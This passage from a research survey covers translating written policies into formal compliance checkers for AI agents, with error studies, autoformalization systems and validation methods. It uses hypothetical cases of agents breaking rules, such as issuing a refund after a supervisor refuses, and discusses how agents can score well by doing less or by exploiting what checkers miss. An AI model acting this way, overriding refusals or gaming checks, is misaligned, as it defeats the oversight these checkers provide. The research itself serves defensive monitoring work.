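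That left 823 rules, or 47% of the original list, and a language model wrote a checker for each. Only 294 of these checkers (17% of the original list) can determine exactly whether their rule was followed. The other 529 look for a visible sign of what the rule requires. For Django's rule that a commit message should begin in the past tense, the checker looks for a verb that ends in "-ed" or is on a list of 118 irregular forms. This checker agreed with a reader on 99.6% of 3,661 commits. The checker for matplotlib's rule that imported code must have a compatible licence is weaker, because it treats new files in one folder as imported code and misses imported code placed elsewhere.

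Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, report a higher share for a simulated flight-booking agent. Of its 20 policies, 16 had deterministic checks from the start. During training, a language model helped to judge the other four:

- mention premium options when they are available;
- suggest a round trip when a return is plausible;
- get explicit confirmation before changing a record;
- never reveal internal pricing codes.

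After the judge agreed poorly with human labels, the researchers wrote deterministic checks for these as well, but they concede that the new checks may miss violations that depend on meaning.

The 16 out of 20 figure is probably too high. Mishra and colleagues designed the policies and the checks together, and some of the 16 contain vague words too. One requires the agent to recommend higher-margin fares "when appropriate". Its checker compares the available fares with the one quoted, so it can't establish whether the recommendation was appropriate.

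| Rules | Number | Checkable by a program | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-CC | 1,759 | 47%, of which about a third exactly | the excluded rules include duplicates |
| PROBE, flight booking | 20 | 80% | the same researchers wrote the rules and the checks |
| PROBE, τ-bench | 10 | 80% | the researchers wrote these ten from a longer policy |
| Rhodes, credit agent | 73 | 67%, and another 27% in part | one agent |
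| Rhodes, regulatory texts | 231 | 66% | a language model assigned the labels |

The credit agent's rules are the best evidence for leaving one vague term to a judge. Of the 24 conditions that code alone couldn't decide, 20 combined code with judgment and four relied on judgment alone.

Other rules in each policy depend on the conversation. *PolicyGuide* (2026) lists 28 requirements in the retail policy of τ²-bench, and checking 14 of them requires reading the dialogue. A formula can use facts from the dialogue if a labeler supplies them, so it may still be possible to encode these 14 requirements.

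Text written to be turned into code can still be ambiguous or vague. *Under-specification as the source of ambiguity and vagueness* reviewed 34 written definitions that hospitals use to find patients with a given condition in their records. Nine institutions wrote them for other hospitals to implement as programs. All 34 left something ambiguous or vague, and the people implementing them had to spend extra time resolving it. The study doesn't show how many patients each gap would affect, so it leaves open whether most cases are clear.

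### The bias from scoring only encodable rules

If the store drops R5 and scores its agent on R1 to R4, an agent that refuses every refund can get a perfect score, because R5 was the only rule that constrained refusals. R5 also protected the customer most directly, while the other four rules mainly protect accounts and the store's money. The bias therefore affects both how high the score is and whose interests it reflects.

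Let *s* be the share of applicable rules that a checker covers, *e* the agent's compliance with those rules and *u* its compliance with the rest. The score reports *e*, but overall compliance is *se* + (1 − *s*)*u*, so the score is too high by

(1 − *s*)(*e* − *u*)

Suppose *s* is 60%. One agent follows 95% of the covered rules and 60% of the rest, and another follows 90% of both. The first agent scores higher, 95% against 90%, but its overall compliance is lower, 81% against 90%. If an agent follows the uncovered rules more often than the covered ones, the score understates its overall compliance. Training on the score makes overstatement more likely because it rewards improvement only on the covered rules.

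SWE-CC allows a limited test of how much the choice of rules matters. When Dang and colleagues kept only the 294 exact checks, compliance rates moved by at most 4.7 percentage points, but some models changed places in the ranking. The comparison is reassuring about approximate checks, but it can't show how agents would have done on the 936 rules that have no check.

Missing evidence further reduces the number of rules that can be scored when the checkers run. The checkers returned a verdict on only 27% of the SWE-CC code-quality rules that applied to a run, mostly because the others needed a type checker or a full test run. An agent can also raise its score by doing less. Six rules applied to one short commit, which passed them all, while a fuller contribution passed 23 out of 24 and scored 96%.

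A score should therefore come with a list of the rules it leaves out. Yu and colleagues do part of this by stating that their headline rates cover only the encoded clauses and only calls that change records. They report that their system cut violations in the airline tasks from 66.3% to 2.6% of those calls, and they place rules about what an agent may say outside its scope. They used 16 hand-written rules as a reference. Kang and colleagues counted 43 requirements in the same policy, though one rule can cover several requirements.

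The store can estimate *u* by having managers grade a random sample of logs against the omitted rules. For R5, grading 100 randomly chosen refusals would estimate the compliance rate to within about ten percentage points.

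## Who writes the encoding and whose reading it fixes

When the policy leaves a question open, the person writing the encoding has to answer it, and every verdict then follows that person's reading. For example, they may have to decide whether R2 limits each refund or the total, and whether "Sure, whatever" counts as explicit consent. The usual candidates for writing the encoding have different strengths.

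| Author | Strength | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Policy owner, such as the store's returns manager | knows what each rule is for and which exceptions the store accepts | can't write formulas and may not know what the tools log |
| Logic expert | knows what a formula means on every possible log | has to guess what the store intended |
| Benchmark builder | knows the tools, the log format and the test cases | often has no real organisation to ask when the text is unclear |
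| Language model with a human reviewer | drafts many formulas quickly | has no authority over the policy, and the reviewer must spot errors in someone else's formulas |

Few people know both the returns policy and the logic. The returns manager would know at once whether two refunds of $150 on one order evade the $200 limit, but seeing that `¬open U verify` wrongly fails log G, in which the customer hangs up after the greeting, is a job for the logic expert.

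### Mistakes in the logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested how well people understand linear temporal logic in its usual form for infinite sequences. Two of them had attended a talk on robot planning where the speaker made a mistake while introducing the logic, and an audience with some knowledge of it didn't notice. In the first round, 90 students in an applied logic course wrote and answered questions. The researchers then put the most revealing questions to three more groups. Most of these questions were about a panel of coloured lights and rules for when each light is on.

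| Participants | Wrong when turning formulas into English | Wrong when turning English into formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had met the logic before | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

The encoder's task is the harder of the two, and the most common mistake in it was leaving out an "always" (□). If the encoder of R4 writes `refund ∧ large ∧ ¬recalled → approved` without the □ in front, the formula applies only to the first step of the log. Hardly any log begins with a refund, so nearly every unapproved refund would pass.

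Other participants added an operator that didn't belong. In R1, the equivalent mistake would be `□¬open U verify`. This formula passes log A, where the identity check comes first. But if the agent greets the customer before checking identity, the formula requires that no order ever be opened after the greeting, so a compliant log fails.

Half of the 57 students, and nine of the 11, confused the ordinary until with the weak one. Research on these errors contains mistakes too. *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019) gives `¬activity2 U activity1` as a correct encoding of the rule that activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 already has. That formula rejects any run in which neither activity happens, though the rule allows it. Greenman and colleagues describe `□red U ¬red` as impossible to satisfy, but any sequence that starts with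 the red light off satisfies it.

The error rates probably overstate how often a careful encoder goes wrong, because the researchers chose questions that people had gotten wrong before. The 57 students could also check only the syntax of their formulas, whereas an encoder can run a formula on sample logs.

Czepa and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 215 computer science students in Vienna. They randomly assigned each student to one of three languages: temporal logic, a query language for streams of events, or a set of patterns such as "a precedes b", much like the DECLARE templates. The students had a week to prepare and 90 minutes to encode five compliance rules from banking, surgery and building renovation. One rule required a bank's branch manager to evaluate the risk of a loan before signing the contract, and barred anyone else from doing either. Three of the researchers graded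 the answers. These are the average scores for meaning, as opposed to syntax:

| Participants | Temporal logic | Event queries | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's students | 28% | 38% | 50% |
| Master's students | 31% | 50% | 47% |
| Those with at least a year's work in industry | 31% | 44% | 49% |

Patterns helped, but students who used them still earned only about half the marks. Their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Among the master's students who used temporal logic, 46% agreed that their formulas were correct. Anand and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that formalising requirements is hard even for experts. Only the 29 researchers come close to being experts, and they got more than a quarter of their formulas wrong.

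### Different readings of the same text

Some of the formulas counted as wrong were correct under a different reading of the question. Greenman and colleagues meant "Blue will turn on" to be true if the blue light is on now or later. Some students took it to mean that the light switches from off to on, a reading the researchers conceded was reasonable. Better training in logic would not remove this kind of disagreement.

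*Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) compared encodings by people who knew both the law and the formal language. Three legally trained research assistants, who had already worked together on encoding Australian legislation, each encoded the same sections of the Copyright Act 1968 in defeasible deontic logic. In the first week they worked alone on the exceptions for research, criticism, parody and news. In the second week they met for two hours to agree on a list of atomic propositions, then separately encoded the sections on what copyright covers and what infringes it.

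The researchers divided the number of propositions that two coders had in common by the average number the two had written. They did the same for whole rules. They then standardized the naming, tense and structure and counted again.

*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) repeated the exercise with two groups of four law students in Dhaka. Both groups had training in a method that builds every proposition from a subject, a predicate and an object. The researchers monitored the groups on some sections and left them to work independently on others. They also matched propositions and rules with different wording but the same meaning.

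| Study and condition | Propositions, as written | Propositions, after matching | Rules, as written | Rules, after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witt and colleagues, working alone | 4% | 40% | 0% | 17% |
| Witt and colleagues, after agreeing on terms | 58% | 85% | 1% | 39% |
| Dhaka groups, working independently | 47% | 58% | 18% | 38% |
| Dhaka groups, with monitoring | 89% | 98% | 87% | 97% |

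The near-perfect agreement in the last row may partly come from the monitors, who could steer both groups towards the same answer. Without monitors, the groups agreed on 38% of rules, despite their training. The conditions within each study also used different sections of the Act, which may explain some of the improvement. None of these figures is precise, because one study had three coders and the other had two groups.

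They also measure whether encodings look alike, not whether they give the same verdicts. Some differences were only in the level of detail, as when one participant wrote 106 propositions in the first week for provisions that another covered with 47. Other differences could matter in court. One participant treated "research or study" as a single proposition, while another separated the two, as an Australian court had done. The Act also lists matters to which "regard shall be had" in judging whether a use is fair, and one of the three participants left out that obligation.

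Two encodings that both look correct can also give different verdicts when a fact is missing. The owner of copyright in a literary work has the exclusive right to rent out recordings of it, unless the work is a computer program. One participant wrote this as a single rule with "not a computer program" among its conditions. Another wrote a general rule and an exception for programs that overrides it. Witt and colleagues accept both as technically sound. But if nobody has recorded whether the work is a program, only the second encoding grants the right, because this logic treats a condition as met only once someone has established it.

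One experiment did compare verdicts on a single log. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* describes how researchers in the US gave 52 programmers the speed readings from an hour-long drive and asked each to write a program that issued speeding tickets. The programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every reading above the limit. The programmers had no legal training, but they all had the same readings, and the rule was about as precise as rules get. They disagreed partly about what counts as one offence, since a long stretch of speeding produces many readings. An encoder of R1 faces the same question if an agent opens three orders before verifying the customer, which could be one breach or three.

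### Starting from code or from a correct run

Benchmark builders can avoid these disputes by writing the rules and their code together instead of translating an existing text. For SOPBench, Li and colleagues designed each constraint by hand as both a sentence for the agent and code for the checker. The first version had 92 constraints. Legal drafters use the term co-drafting for a similar practice, in which they write a statute and its code together.

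Writing the prose and the code together makes it easier to keep them consistent but doesn't guarantee it. Li and colleagues describe the age rule for a driving test as "at least 16" in one example and "above 16" in another. On a plain reading, a customer who is exactly 16 meets only the first. If such a mismatch reached the benchmark, an agent that followed the prose could fail, because the code serves as the ground truth.

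The larger drawback is that the procedures are less realistic. People who write text to go with code have little reason to include a vague word such as "reasonable", an exception three pages away from its rule, or a line that contradicts another. A benchmark built this way can usefully test whether agents follow clear rules, but company manuals are seldom so clear.

Elkoussy and Perez also avoid translating a written procedure. They write AgentLTL constraints directly in terms of tools and their arguments, and in their benchmark the constraints come from a program's correct runs. Nobody has to interpret a manual, and the constraints always match the program. But constraints taken from a single run can penalize harmless changes in order, and they cover only the situations that arose in that run. Constraints drawn from log A would omit R4 and R5, because log A contains no large refund and no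 refusal. Elkoussy and Perez avoid this gap in coverage by generating a new reference run for each task. The program that generates the runs is then the real policy, and whoever wrote it has already decided every doubtful case.

Neither benchmark starts from a manual written for people, so neither can measure how much meaning is lost in encoding one. A store could use the first method for a new policy, with the returns manager present when the code is written, but using it for an existing manual would mean replacing the text that staff already follow.

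### Who answers for the reading

When a procedure is ambiguous, whoever encodes it makes policy by choosing a reading, even if no one intended that. In the NOMOS study, a more permissive reading of one clause nearly halved the violation rate. A team that encodes the procedure for its own agent has a reason to prefer the lenient reading, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the team chose that reading in good faith.

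In law, only the courts can decide what a statute means, so Witt and colleagues call an encoded statute "just one subjective interpretation". They cite as a warning Australia's robodebt system, which automatically matched data to find people the welfare agency had supposedly overpaid. The government raised hundreds of thousands of false debts because of legal errors in the code, and settled a class action worth more than A$1.8 billion.

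Australian courts rule only on actual disputes, so they can't advise the government's coders in advance. A store's returns manager can answer a question the same afternoon, so an encoder who guesses there has much less excuse. Automated pipelines can lose this advantage. In MENTOR, one model translates the manual and another writes test cases from it, and if they can't agree on a case, a third settles it by consulting the manual. The procedure Anand and colleagues describe has no step for telling the company that its text was unclear.

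The remedy is to have the owner approve the readings and to link each formula to the sentence it came from. For the limit in R2, the record might look like this:

- **Source:** "refund no more than the customer paid"
- **Reading chosen:** the limit applies to all refunds on an order together
- **Reading rejected:** the limit applies to each refund separately
- **Log that separates them:** log F
- **Approved by:** the returns manager, with the date

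With such a record, an agent's developer who disputes a verdict can see whether the complaint is about the formula, the reading or the policy. It also identifies the policy sentences that the checker ignores, since those have no formula. When the store changes a sentence, the encoder knows which formulas to revisit. Czepa and colleagues report from their work with companies that rules pass from legal texts into internal policies, then into models and code. They add that rules are often hard to trace through these stages and are often obsolete by the time the software supports them.

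*Explainability by design* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method of legal coding that starts from a fragment of text and works towards the rule, so that the path between them explains the rule. However, the links between text and formulas are not always one to one. R4 with its reseller exception may rest on sentences from two parts of a manual, and one sentence may produce several formulas. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) notes that coders long treated the task as a literal translation, and that researchers now doubt the value of that approach. A link also shows only where a formula came from, so a wrong formula can still be linked to the right text.

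An owner who can't read temporal logic can still approve an encoding written in patterns. Czepa and Zdun found in two experiments with 216 participants that people understood patterns better than temporal-logic formulas. *On the Understandability of Semantic Constraints for Behavioral Software Architecture Compliance* reports an experiment in which 190 participants understood patterns about as well as ordinary prose. But an owner who approves "*verify* precedes *open*" has approved only the order of the two steps. The owner also needs to approve the labeler's definition of *open*, which may or may not include a call to `search_orders`.

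Encoding is slow. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* reports an anecdotal estimate that a proficient coder encodes four or five pages of legal text a day, and says that burnout is common. At that rate, if each of the 698 documents in Sierra's simulated bank were a page long, one person would need 140 to 175 working days, not counting meetings with the owner. An owner faced with hundreds of formulas may also sign them all without reading them, so the recorded approval would not reflect an actual decision.

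It is therefore better to ask the owner about readings than about formulas, and only where two plausible readings give different verdicts on a realistic log. The encoder can handle the rest and mark doubtful terms, as the coders in Witt and colleagues' study did with an asterisk. This depends on the encoder noticing that a sentence has two readings. Having a second person independently encode a sample of the rules is a good way to find ambiguities the first person missed.

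## Translating policy text into checkers with language models

Encoding a long manual by hand would take weeks at four or five pages a day, so many builders now have a language model draft the encoding. Researchers call this autoformalization. It is cheap, but checking that the rules preserve the manual's meaning is harder. For MENTOR, the call-blocking system, Anand and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 on a $100-a-month subscription to translate each manual once, then reused the resulting rules for every task.

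Most systems work in roughly the same way:

1. Split the text into single rules, each with a condition and a required behaviour.
2. Match the terms of each rule to tools and their arguments.
3. Draft a formula or a piece of code for each rule.
4. Test the draft on example trajectories or with a solver.
5. Send any failures back to the model for repair.

Meaning can be lost as early as step 1, because an exception often appears in a different sentence from its rule. For SWE-CC, the benchmark built from contribution guidelines, Dang and colleagues had the model record each rule along with any surrounding text that grants an exception. They also gave it some files in raw form, because templates for code contributions often keep their instructions in hidden comments, and a model that reads only the displayed page can interpret a rule as its opposite.

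### Translating R4

Suppose a model encodes R4, the rule on approval for large refunds, with the formula given earlier, `□(refund ∧ large ∧ ¬recalled → approved)`, and defines its terms like this:

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| *refund* | a call to `issue_refund` |
| *large* | the amount in that call is above 200 |
| *recalled* | the latest `get_order` result for the same order shows a recall |
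| *approved* | an earlier call to `request_approval` for the same order |

The formula is correct, so a reviewer who read only it would accept it. But the last definition wrongly counts a request for approval as an approval. In log N, the agent verifies the customer, opens order 17 and gets agreement to a $300 refund. It then asks the supervisor for approval, is refused, and issues the refund anyway.

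| Test trajectory | Correct verdict | Verdict of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| $300 refund after the supervisor approves | pass | pass |
| $300 refund with no request | breach | breach |
| $300 refund for a recalled item, no request | pass | pass |
| $80 refund | pass, vacuously | pass, vacuously |
| Log N: $300 refund after the supervisor refuses | breach | pass |

The repair is to define *approved* as an earlier call for the same order that returned "approved". (An approval for $250 would still cover a $2,000 refund on that order, so the definition should compare the amounts too.)

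The faulty draft passes the top four tests, which anyone could write from the sentence alone. Coming up with log N requires thinking about what the tool might return, so several research groups have looked for ways to find trajectories like it automatically.

### How MANTRA looks for disagreements

MANTRA, by Anand and colleagues, generates compliance benchmarks from manuals. It has GPT-5.4 write two formal versions of the same passage and uses the SMT solver Z3 to look for trajectories on which they disagree. MANTRA first cuts the manual into chunks, and a language model finds the cross-references between them. A program then samples a few chunks, favouring the least used. For each sample, the model picks the relevant tools and invents four tasks with specific names and amounts.

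The model then writes the two versions separately:

- **The checks** belong to one task. They list calls that the agent must or must not make, with their arguments, and the order of some calls.
- **The world model** covers the whole sample. For each tool, it states what must be true before a call (the preconditions) and what the call changes (the effects).

The model writes only in a small typed language. A program translates that into constraints for the Z3 solver, or returns an error if, for example, a tool's name is wrong.

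The in-stock monitor task shows how a disagreement leads to a repair. The early checks required calls to `check_inventory` and `assign_warehouse_picker` in any order, but the world model allowed a picker to be assigned only after an inventory check. Z3 found a two-call trajectory that assigned the picker first, which passed the checks but violated the world model. The language model then added a check on the order of the two calls.

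This search for checks that are too weak is the forward query. Z3 looks for a trajectory in which

- all the checks hold;
- every tool has the effects that the world model gives it;
- tools that the checks don't mention also respect their preconditions;
- at least one tool that the checks do mention runs when its preconditions are false.

If Z3 finds a conflict, either the checks are too weak or the world model is too strict. A language model compares the conflicts from all the tasks in the sample to see whether a single fault in the world model explains them. It attributes any remaining conflicts to faults in the checks.

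As printed, the formula for the added check in the monitor example requires only that some inventory check comes before some picker assignment. It would still be true if an agent assigned a picker, checked the inventory and then assigned a picker again. Another forward query should find this trajectory, because the first assignment violates the world model.

The backward query looks for checks that are too strict, one check at a time. For a check c, Z3 tries to satisfy

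world model ∧ all the other checks ∧ ¬c

A solution is a trajectory that the world model allows and that fails only because of check c. A language model then decides whether to delete c. This decision matters a great deal because the world model can't require a call. If the returns desk had a check requiring the agent to explain a refusal, the world model would still allow the agent to refuse without explaining why, so the query would flag a correct check. The solver can't distinguish a real duty like this from an invented one.

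Both queries cover trajectories of up to 16 calls. Anand and colleagues chose this limit because most tasks need only a few steps and because proving that no conflict exists takes much longer as the limit rises. They dropped any task that still had a conflict after five rounds of repair.

| Stage | Test cases |
|---|---|
| Generated | 703 |
| Passed the forward query | 373 |
| Passed the backward query | 297 |
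| Kept after the researchers' inspection | 285 |

The cases come from six domains: company purchasing and travel, a doctor's job in the video game *Sneaky Sasquatch*, airline cabin safety, and the retail, airline and telecom parts of τ²-bench. The cabin-safety manual has 16,644 words and comes with 148 tools. These totals are more reliable than the published figures for each domain. The airline row of MANTRA's table shows 57 cases after the backward query but 49 after the forward one, which is impossible if each stage filters the output of the previous one. MENTOR's tests reuse these cases and have 44 airline tasks and 57 retail tasks, the reverse of the numbers in MANTRA's table.

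More than half of the generated cases failed at least one of the two queries. Anand and colleagues think more rounds would have fixed many of them, and observe that the conflicts left for a human mostly came from ambiguity in the manual. Dropping those cases therefore biases the benchmark towards the manual's clearer passages, so agents may look more compliant on it than they would in real work. Model strength also matters. With the open-weight Qwen3.6, only 11 of 48 cases passed within 13 rounds, and two smaller models couldn't reliably write valid syntax.

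Anand and colleagues then ran six agents five times on every task and classified the 10,895 failed checks. In 58%, a required call was missing. In another 18%, an ordering check failed because a call it referred to was missing. Only 2% were purely ordering errors. They conclude that agents mostly fail by skipping lookups, which is plausible because the tools most often missing were lookups such as `check_inventory`. But a required call also counts as missing if the agent makes it with different arguments, so some of the 58% could come from checks that are too strict about arguments.

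### Why agreement is weaker than correctness

If both versions of R4 treated a request as an approval, Z3 would find no disagreement and log N would pass. The queries compare the two versions with each other, not with the manual. The same model writes both versions from the same passage, so if it misreads a phrase in one, it may well misread it in the other. Writing them separately helps only to the extent that the mistakes are independent.

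Suppose the model misreads a rule in 10% of its attempts, and a query comparing the two versions always finds a mistake that occurs in only one of them. If the mistakes are independent, both versions are wrong in 1% of cases, and not always in the same way. If every misreading comes from the wording of the rule, both are wrong in 10% of cases, and the query finds none of the mistakes.

Anand and colleagues inspected every case that passed and found none in which the model had made the same mistake in both versions. This is encouraging, but they were reviewing their own benchmark, and they also found errors of other kinds that both queries had missed:

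- Some checks allowed only one call to `run_mineral_test`, although the manual set no such limit.
- Some airline checks demanded city names such as "New York" where the tool expected airport codes such as "JFK".
- A check on a delivery address would have rejected "United Kingdom" in place of "UK".
- The manual told doctors to give diabetic patients insulin or a food high in glucose, "for example, Cookies". The check accepted only cookies.

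They removed or corrected these, and regard most of them as engineering problems. But an invented limit or a lost "for example" changes the meaning, and the solver missed these changes because they don't contradict the world model. The cookies example also shows a drawback of working in samples, since another part of the manual listed other foods high in glucose, but that chunk wasn't in the sample.

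At least one error seems to have survived the inspection. In one case that the paper presents in detail, a patient has a faint glow. The manual treats this as a sign of radiation poisoning and prescribes anti-radiation medication. The printed checks instead require the agent to give a medicine called `bed_rest`, so an agent that followed the manual would fail.

To resolve the mismatch over airport codes, Anand and colleagues suggest having the solver produce a trajectory that satisfies both versions and then running it on the real tools. A call to book a flight from "New York" would return an error even if both versions accepted it.

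### Testing drafts with examples

MENTOR's three-model loop uses labelled examples in place of a second formal version. One model, the evaluator, writes test cases that include the tools' results and labels each case as compliant or not. A program runs the draft rules on these cases and sends every disagreement back to the translator, which can revise the rule or contest the label by citing the manual. The third model, the orchestrator, settles any remaining disagreements. The loop ends when the rules and labels agree or after a fixed number of rounds. Anand and colleagues describe agreement as some evidence, but not proof, that the rules match the manual.

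This method could catch the error in R4, but only if the evaluator writes a test that includes a supervisor's refusal. Z3 searches every trajectory up to its limit, whereas this method tests only the trajectories the evaluator writes.

Anand and colleagues also varied the model that translated the policy and measured how often agents completed a task compliantly in all three runs. On the purchasing and travel tasks, an agent using Qwen3 did so 64% of the time with rules written by Claude Opus 5 and 34% with rules written by Qwen3.8. They conclude that the loop needs a strong model. The retail results are less clear because the model that wrote the best rules differed between agents. These figures measure the whole system, including its advice to the agent, so they are only indirect evidence of the rules' accuracy.

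Another of their comparisons raises doubts about how much the loop contributes. They had Claude Opus 5 write rules in AgentSpec, an existing language for blocking agents' calls, once with the loop and once with a simpler method that showed the model four or five of the benchmark's test cases. Across 16 pairings of agent and domain, the loop did better in six, worse in seven and the same in three. A handful of real graded cases may therefore help as much as many rounds of the loop. A store whose managers have already judged trajectories should probably give some of them to the translator and keep the rest for testing.

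For SWE-CC, Dang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write each checker in two parts. The precondition picks out what the rule applies to, such as every commit the agent made, and the post-condition decides whether each one complies. Where possible, each checker comes with at least three kinds of synthetic test: one that satisfies the rule, one that breaks it and one to which it doesn't apply. If a checker fails a test, the model revises it. The average rule is 12 words long, and its checker is 43 lines of code.

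There are 2,603 of these tests, and 767 of the 823 checkers have all three kinds. Most of the other 56 can't reach all three outcomes because the necessary evidence is missing or the rule concerns a human contributor. The test where the rule doesn't apply is especially useful because it prevents a vacuous pass from counting as compliance. But three tests are too few to catch every error. The faulty draft of R4 would pass one of each kind, and a model that has misread a rule will probably repeat the misreading in its tests. The tests still record how the model interpreted the rule, so the policy's owner can dispute that interpretation without reading code.

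### Critics, guard code and proofs

Mondl and colleagues use Gemini 3 Pro to draft their Cedar rules and two critics to check the drafts. The "hard" critic is ordinary software that rejects drafts with syntax errors, unknown tools, contradictions or rules that can never apply. The "soft" critic uses two calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether the draft matches the policy text. Only the soft critic could detect the fault in R4, because the rule is valid, consistent and applicable.

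They tested the Cedar rules on MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with medical records. The test used a policy of 88 rules that Hong, She and colleagues (2026) had added to the benchmark in *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents*, where they coded 23 of the rules by hand. In a replay of logged runs without guardrails, the Cedar rules blocked all 89 runs that tried to change a record. Across the other test conditions, they blocked between 94% and 100% of such runs.

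Mondl and colleagues present the high block rate as evidence of coverage, but it is weak evidence of accuracy, since a checker that blocked every change would have scored 100% throughout. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, both depend on whether the agent had restated the patient's identity and the user had confirmed the change, so an agent that never seeks confirmation breaks both at every attempt. These may well be real breaches of the policy, but the block rate would be equally high if the rules were far too strict.

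Other systems generate ordinary code. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, compile a policy document into guard code for each tool. The guard runs before the agent's call is executed. They tested this on the airline tasks of τ-bench and describe the results as preliminary.

A proof can rule out coding mistakes in a checker, but only relative to a formal specification. The verifiers in *interwhen* use the proof language Lean. *FormalJudge* (2026) has a model break requirements into small constraints and express them in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. If the specification of R4 mistakenly defined *approved* as a request to the supervisor, Lean or Dafny could prove the checker correct and the checker would still pass log N, because the proof does not cover the step from the policy sentence to the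 specification.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues at Amazon Web Services, 2025) reports soundness above 99%, the highest accuracy figure in this area. The system translates a policy into logic, with optional human help. It then translates a statement, such as a chatbot's answer, several times, compares the translations and tests whether the statement follows from the policy. Soundness here means only that the system almost never certifies an invalid statement as valid.

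The figure doesn't count valid statements that the system fails to certify, so a system that certified nothing would be perfectly sound. It also isn't the share of a policy's rules that the model translated correctly. Anand and colleagues add that the method checks finished text, whereas a checker for agents has to judge a sequence of tool calls.

### Common translation errors

The errors in these systems fall into five groups. The right-hand column gives an example from the published drafts and rules.

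| Error | What it could do to R4 | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | the exception for recalled items disappears | a Cedar rule forbids duplicate entries outright, though the policy lets the user confirm one |
| Wrong scope | one approval covers refunds on every order | a Cedar rule requires a new record to name some patient, where the policy means the confirmed one |
| Lost or reversed order | approval after the refund counts | MANTRA's early checks let the agent assign a picker before checking the inventory |
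| Invented rule | the agent may ask for approval only once | a Cedar rule caps a search at 50 records, though the policy only says to retrieve what is needed |
| Over-exact argument | the request must give the reason as "faulty kettle" | MANTRA's check accepts only cookies |

Dropping a condition from a rule can cause false alarms or missed violations. If R4 loses its exception, the checker raises false alarms about recalled items, and if R4 loses the requirement that the supervisor said yes, the checker misses violations such as the one in log N. Specifying a call's arguments too exactly causes false alarms when the call is required, as with the cookies, and missed violations when the call is forbidden. For example, the cabin-safety manual says not to tell passengers about a bomb threat. Anand and colleagues note that banning all announcements would be too broad, while banning one exact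 sentence would be useless because the agent could word the announcement differently.

Some errors occur because a model encodes the rule it expects instead of the one in the text. Django's convention is to write commit messages in the past tense, while most projects use the imperative. Dang and colleagues warn that a checker based on the usual convention would reject Django contributors' correct messages and accept incorrect ones. The same could happen with a store policy that requires approval for refunds below a certain amount rather than above it. A reviewer who also expects the usual rule could easily miss the error.

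Others come from the limits of the target language. Mondl and colleagues explain in their rule files that plain Cedar couldn't compare the patient named in a new record with the one confirmed earlier, so the rule in the table tests only that a patient is named. They added a separate rule that catches mismatches using a comparison made by outside code. An earlier draft also blocked every urgent order, though the policy allows one if the user asks for it. Both critics work on the text of the rules, but testing the rules on a trajectory in which the user asks for an urgent order would have exposed the fault.

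A solver is good at finding ordering requirements that the translation lost and, if the other version is right, conditions that it dropped. It is poor at finding rules that the translation invented or arguments that it specified too exactly, because a trajectory can satisfy these without contradicting anything else. Test examples catch these errors more easily if they include harmless variations, such as a second lookup, a different food or an address in another format.

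### How much meaning is lost

These studies give partial figures on rules that never get a checker and on checkers that misstate their rule, but none measures what share of a policy's meaning the checkers capture.

The Cedar rules leave out more of the policy than the block rates suggest. According to comments in the published files, the medical policy's eight sections contain 56 items, and only 17 of them (30%) have rules. Four sections have no rules because they concern matters such as how the agent presents itself. Hong and colleagues' hand-written code covered 23 of 88 rules (26%). The two counts divide the policy differently, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they don't show a large advantage for the automatic translation.

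SWE-CC allows a rough estimate of both losses together. The model extracted 1,759 rules and wrote checkers for 823, and two reviewers accepted 87.2% of a sample of 150. If that rate holds for all 823, about 718 checkers are acceptable, which is 41% of the extracted rules. That figure is probably too low, since the researchers left out duplicates and recommendations on purpose, but it could also be too high because it doesn't count rules the model failed to extract.

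## Testing an encoding against human judgments of compliance

The 87.2% acceptance rate for SWE-CC's checkers comes from reviewers who read the code. A more direct test is to give people the policy and a set of trajectories, ask them which trajectories comply, and compare their answers with the checker's. Comparing two formal versions of the same text, as MANTRA does, can't replace this test because both versions may contain the same misreading.

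### Setting up the comparison

The annotators should read the policy but not the formula. Someone who has seen the faulty draft of R4, which defines *approved* as an earlier call to `request_approval`, may look only for that call. Someone who knows only that the policy requires a supervisor's approval is more likely to check the call's result, which in log N is a refusal.

Annotators should work separately, without seeing the checker's verdicts. For each rule, they need four possible answers (followed, broken, didn't apply, can't tell) and a place to note the step that decided their answer. The "didn't apply" answer keeps vacuous passes out of the agreement figures.

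Annotators and the checker should normally see the same log. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) had language models judge agent logs in full and then with some detail hidden, for example by collapsing several operations into one. Up to 31% of the verdicts that were correct on the full log became wrong or disappeared, and restoring the detail recovered 85.5% of those. People can't judge hidden steps either, so if annotators read the whole conversation while the checker gets only tool calls, they may disagree even if the formula is right. To test its logging, a store can show annotators the checker's version first and the full conversation afterwards, and note which verdicts change.

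Choosing the logs is difficult because breaches are usually rare. If 2% of conversations breach R3, a random sample of 100 contains two breaches on average, and about 13% of such samples contain none. Sampling separately from the logs that the checker flagged and those that it passed works better. For example, if the checker flags 150 of 10,000 conversations, the annotators would read a random selection from the 150 and another from the remaining 9,850.

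| Checker's verdict | Logs | Logs read | Breaches found | Estimated breaches in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 150 | 100 | 80 | 120 |
| Pass | 9,850 | 200 | 2 | 99 |

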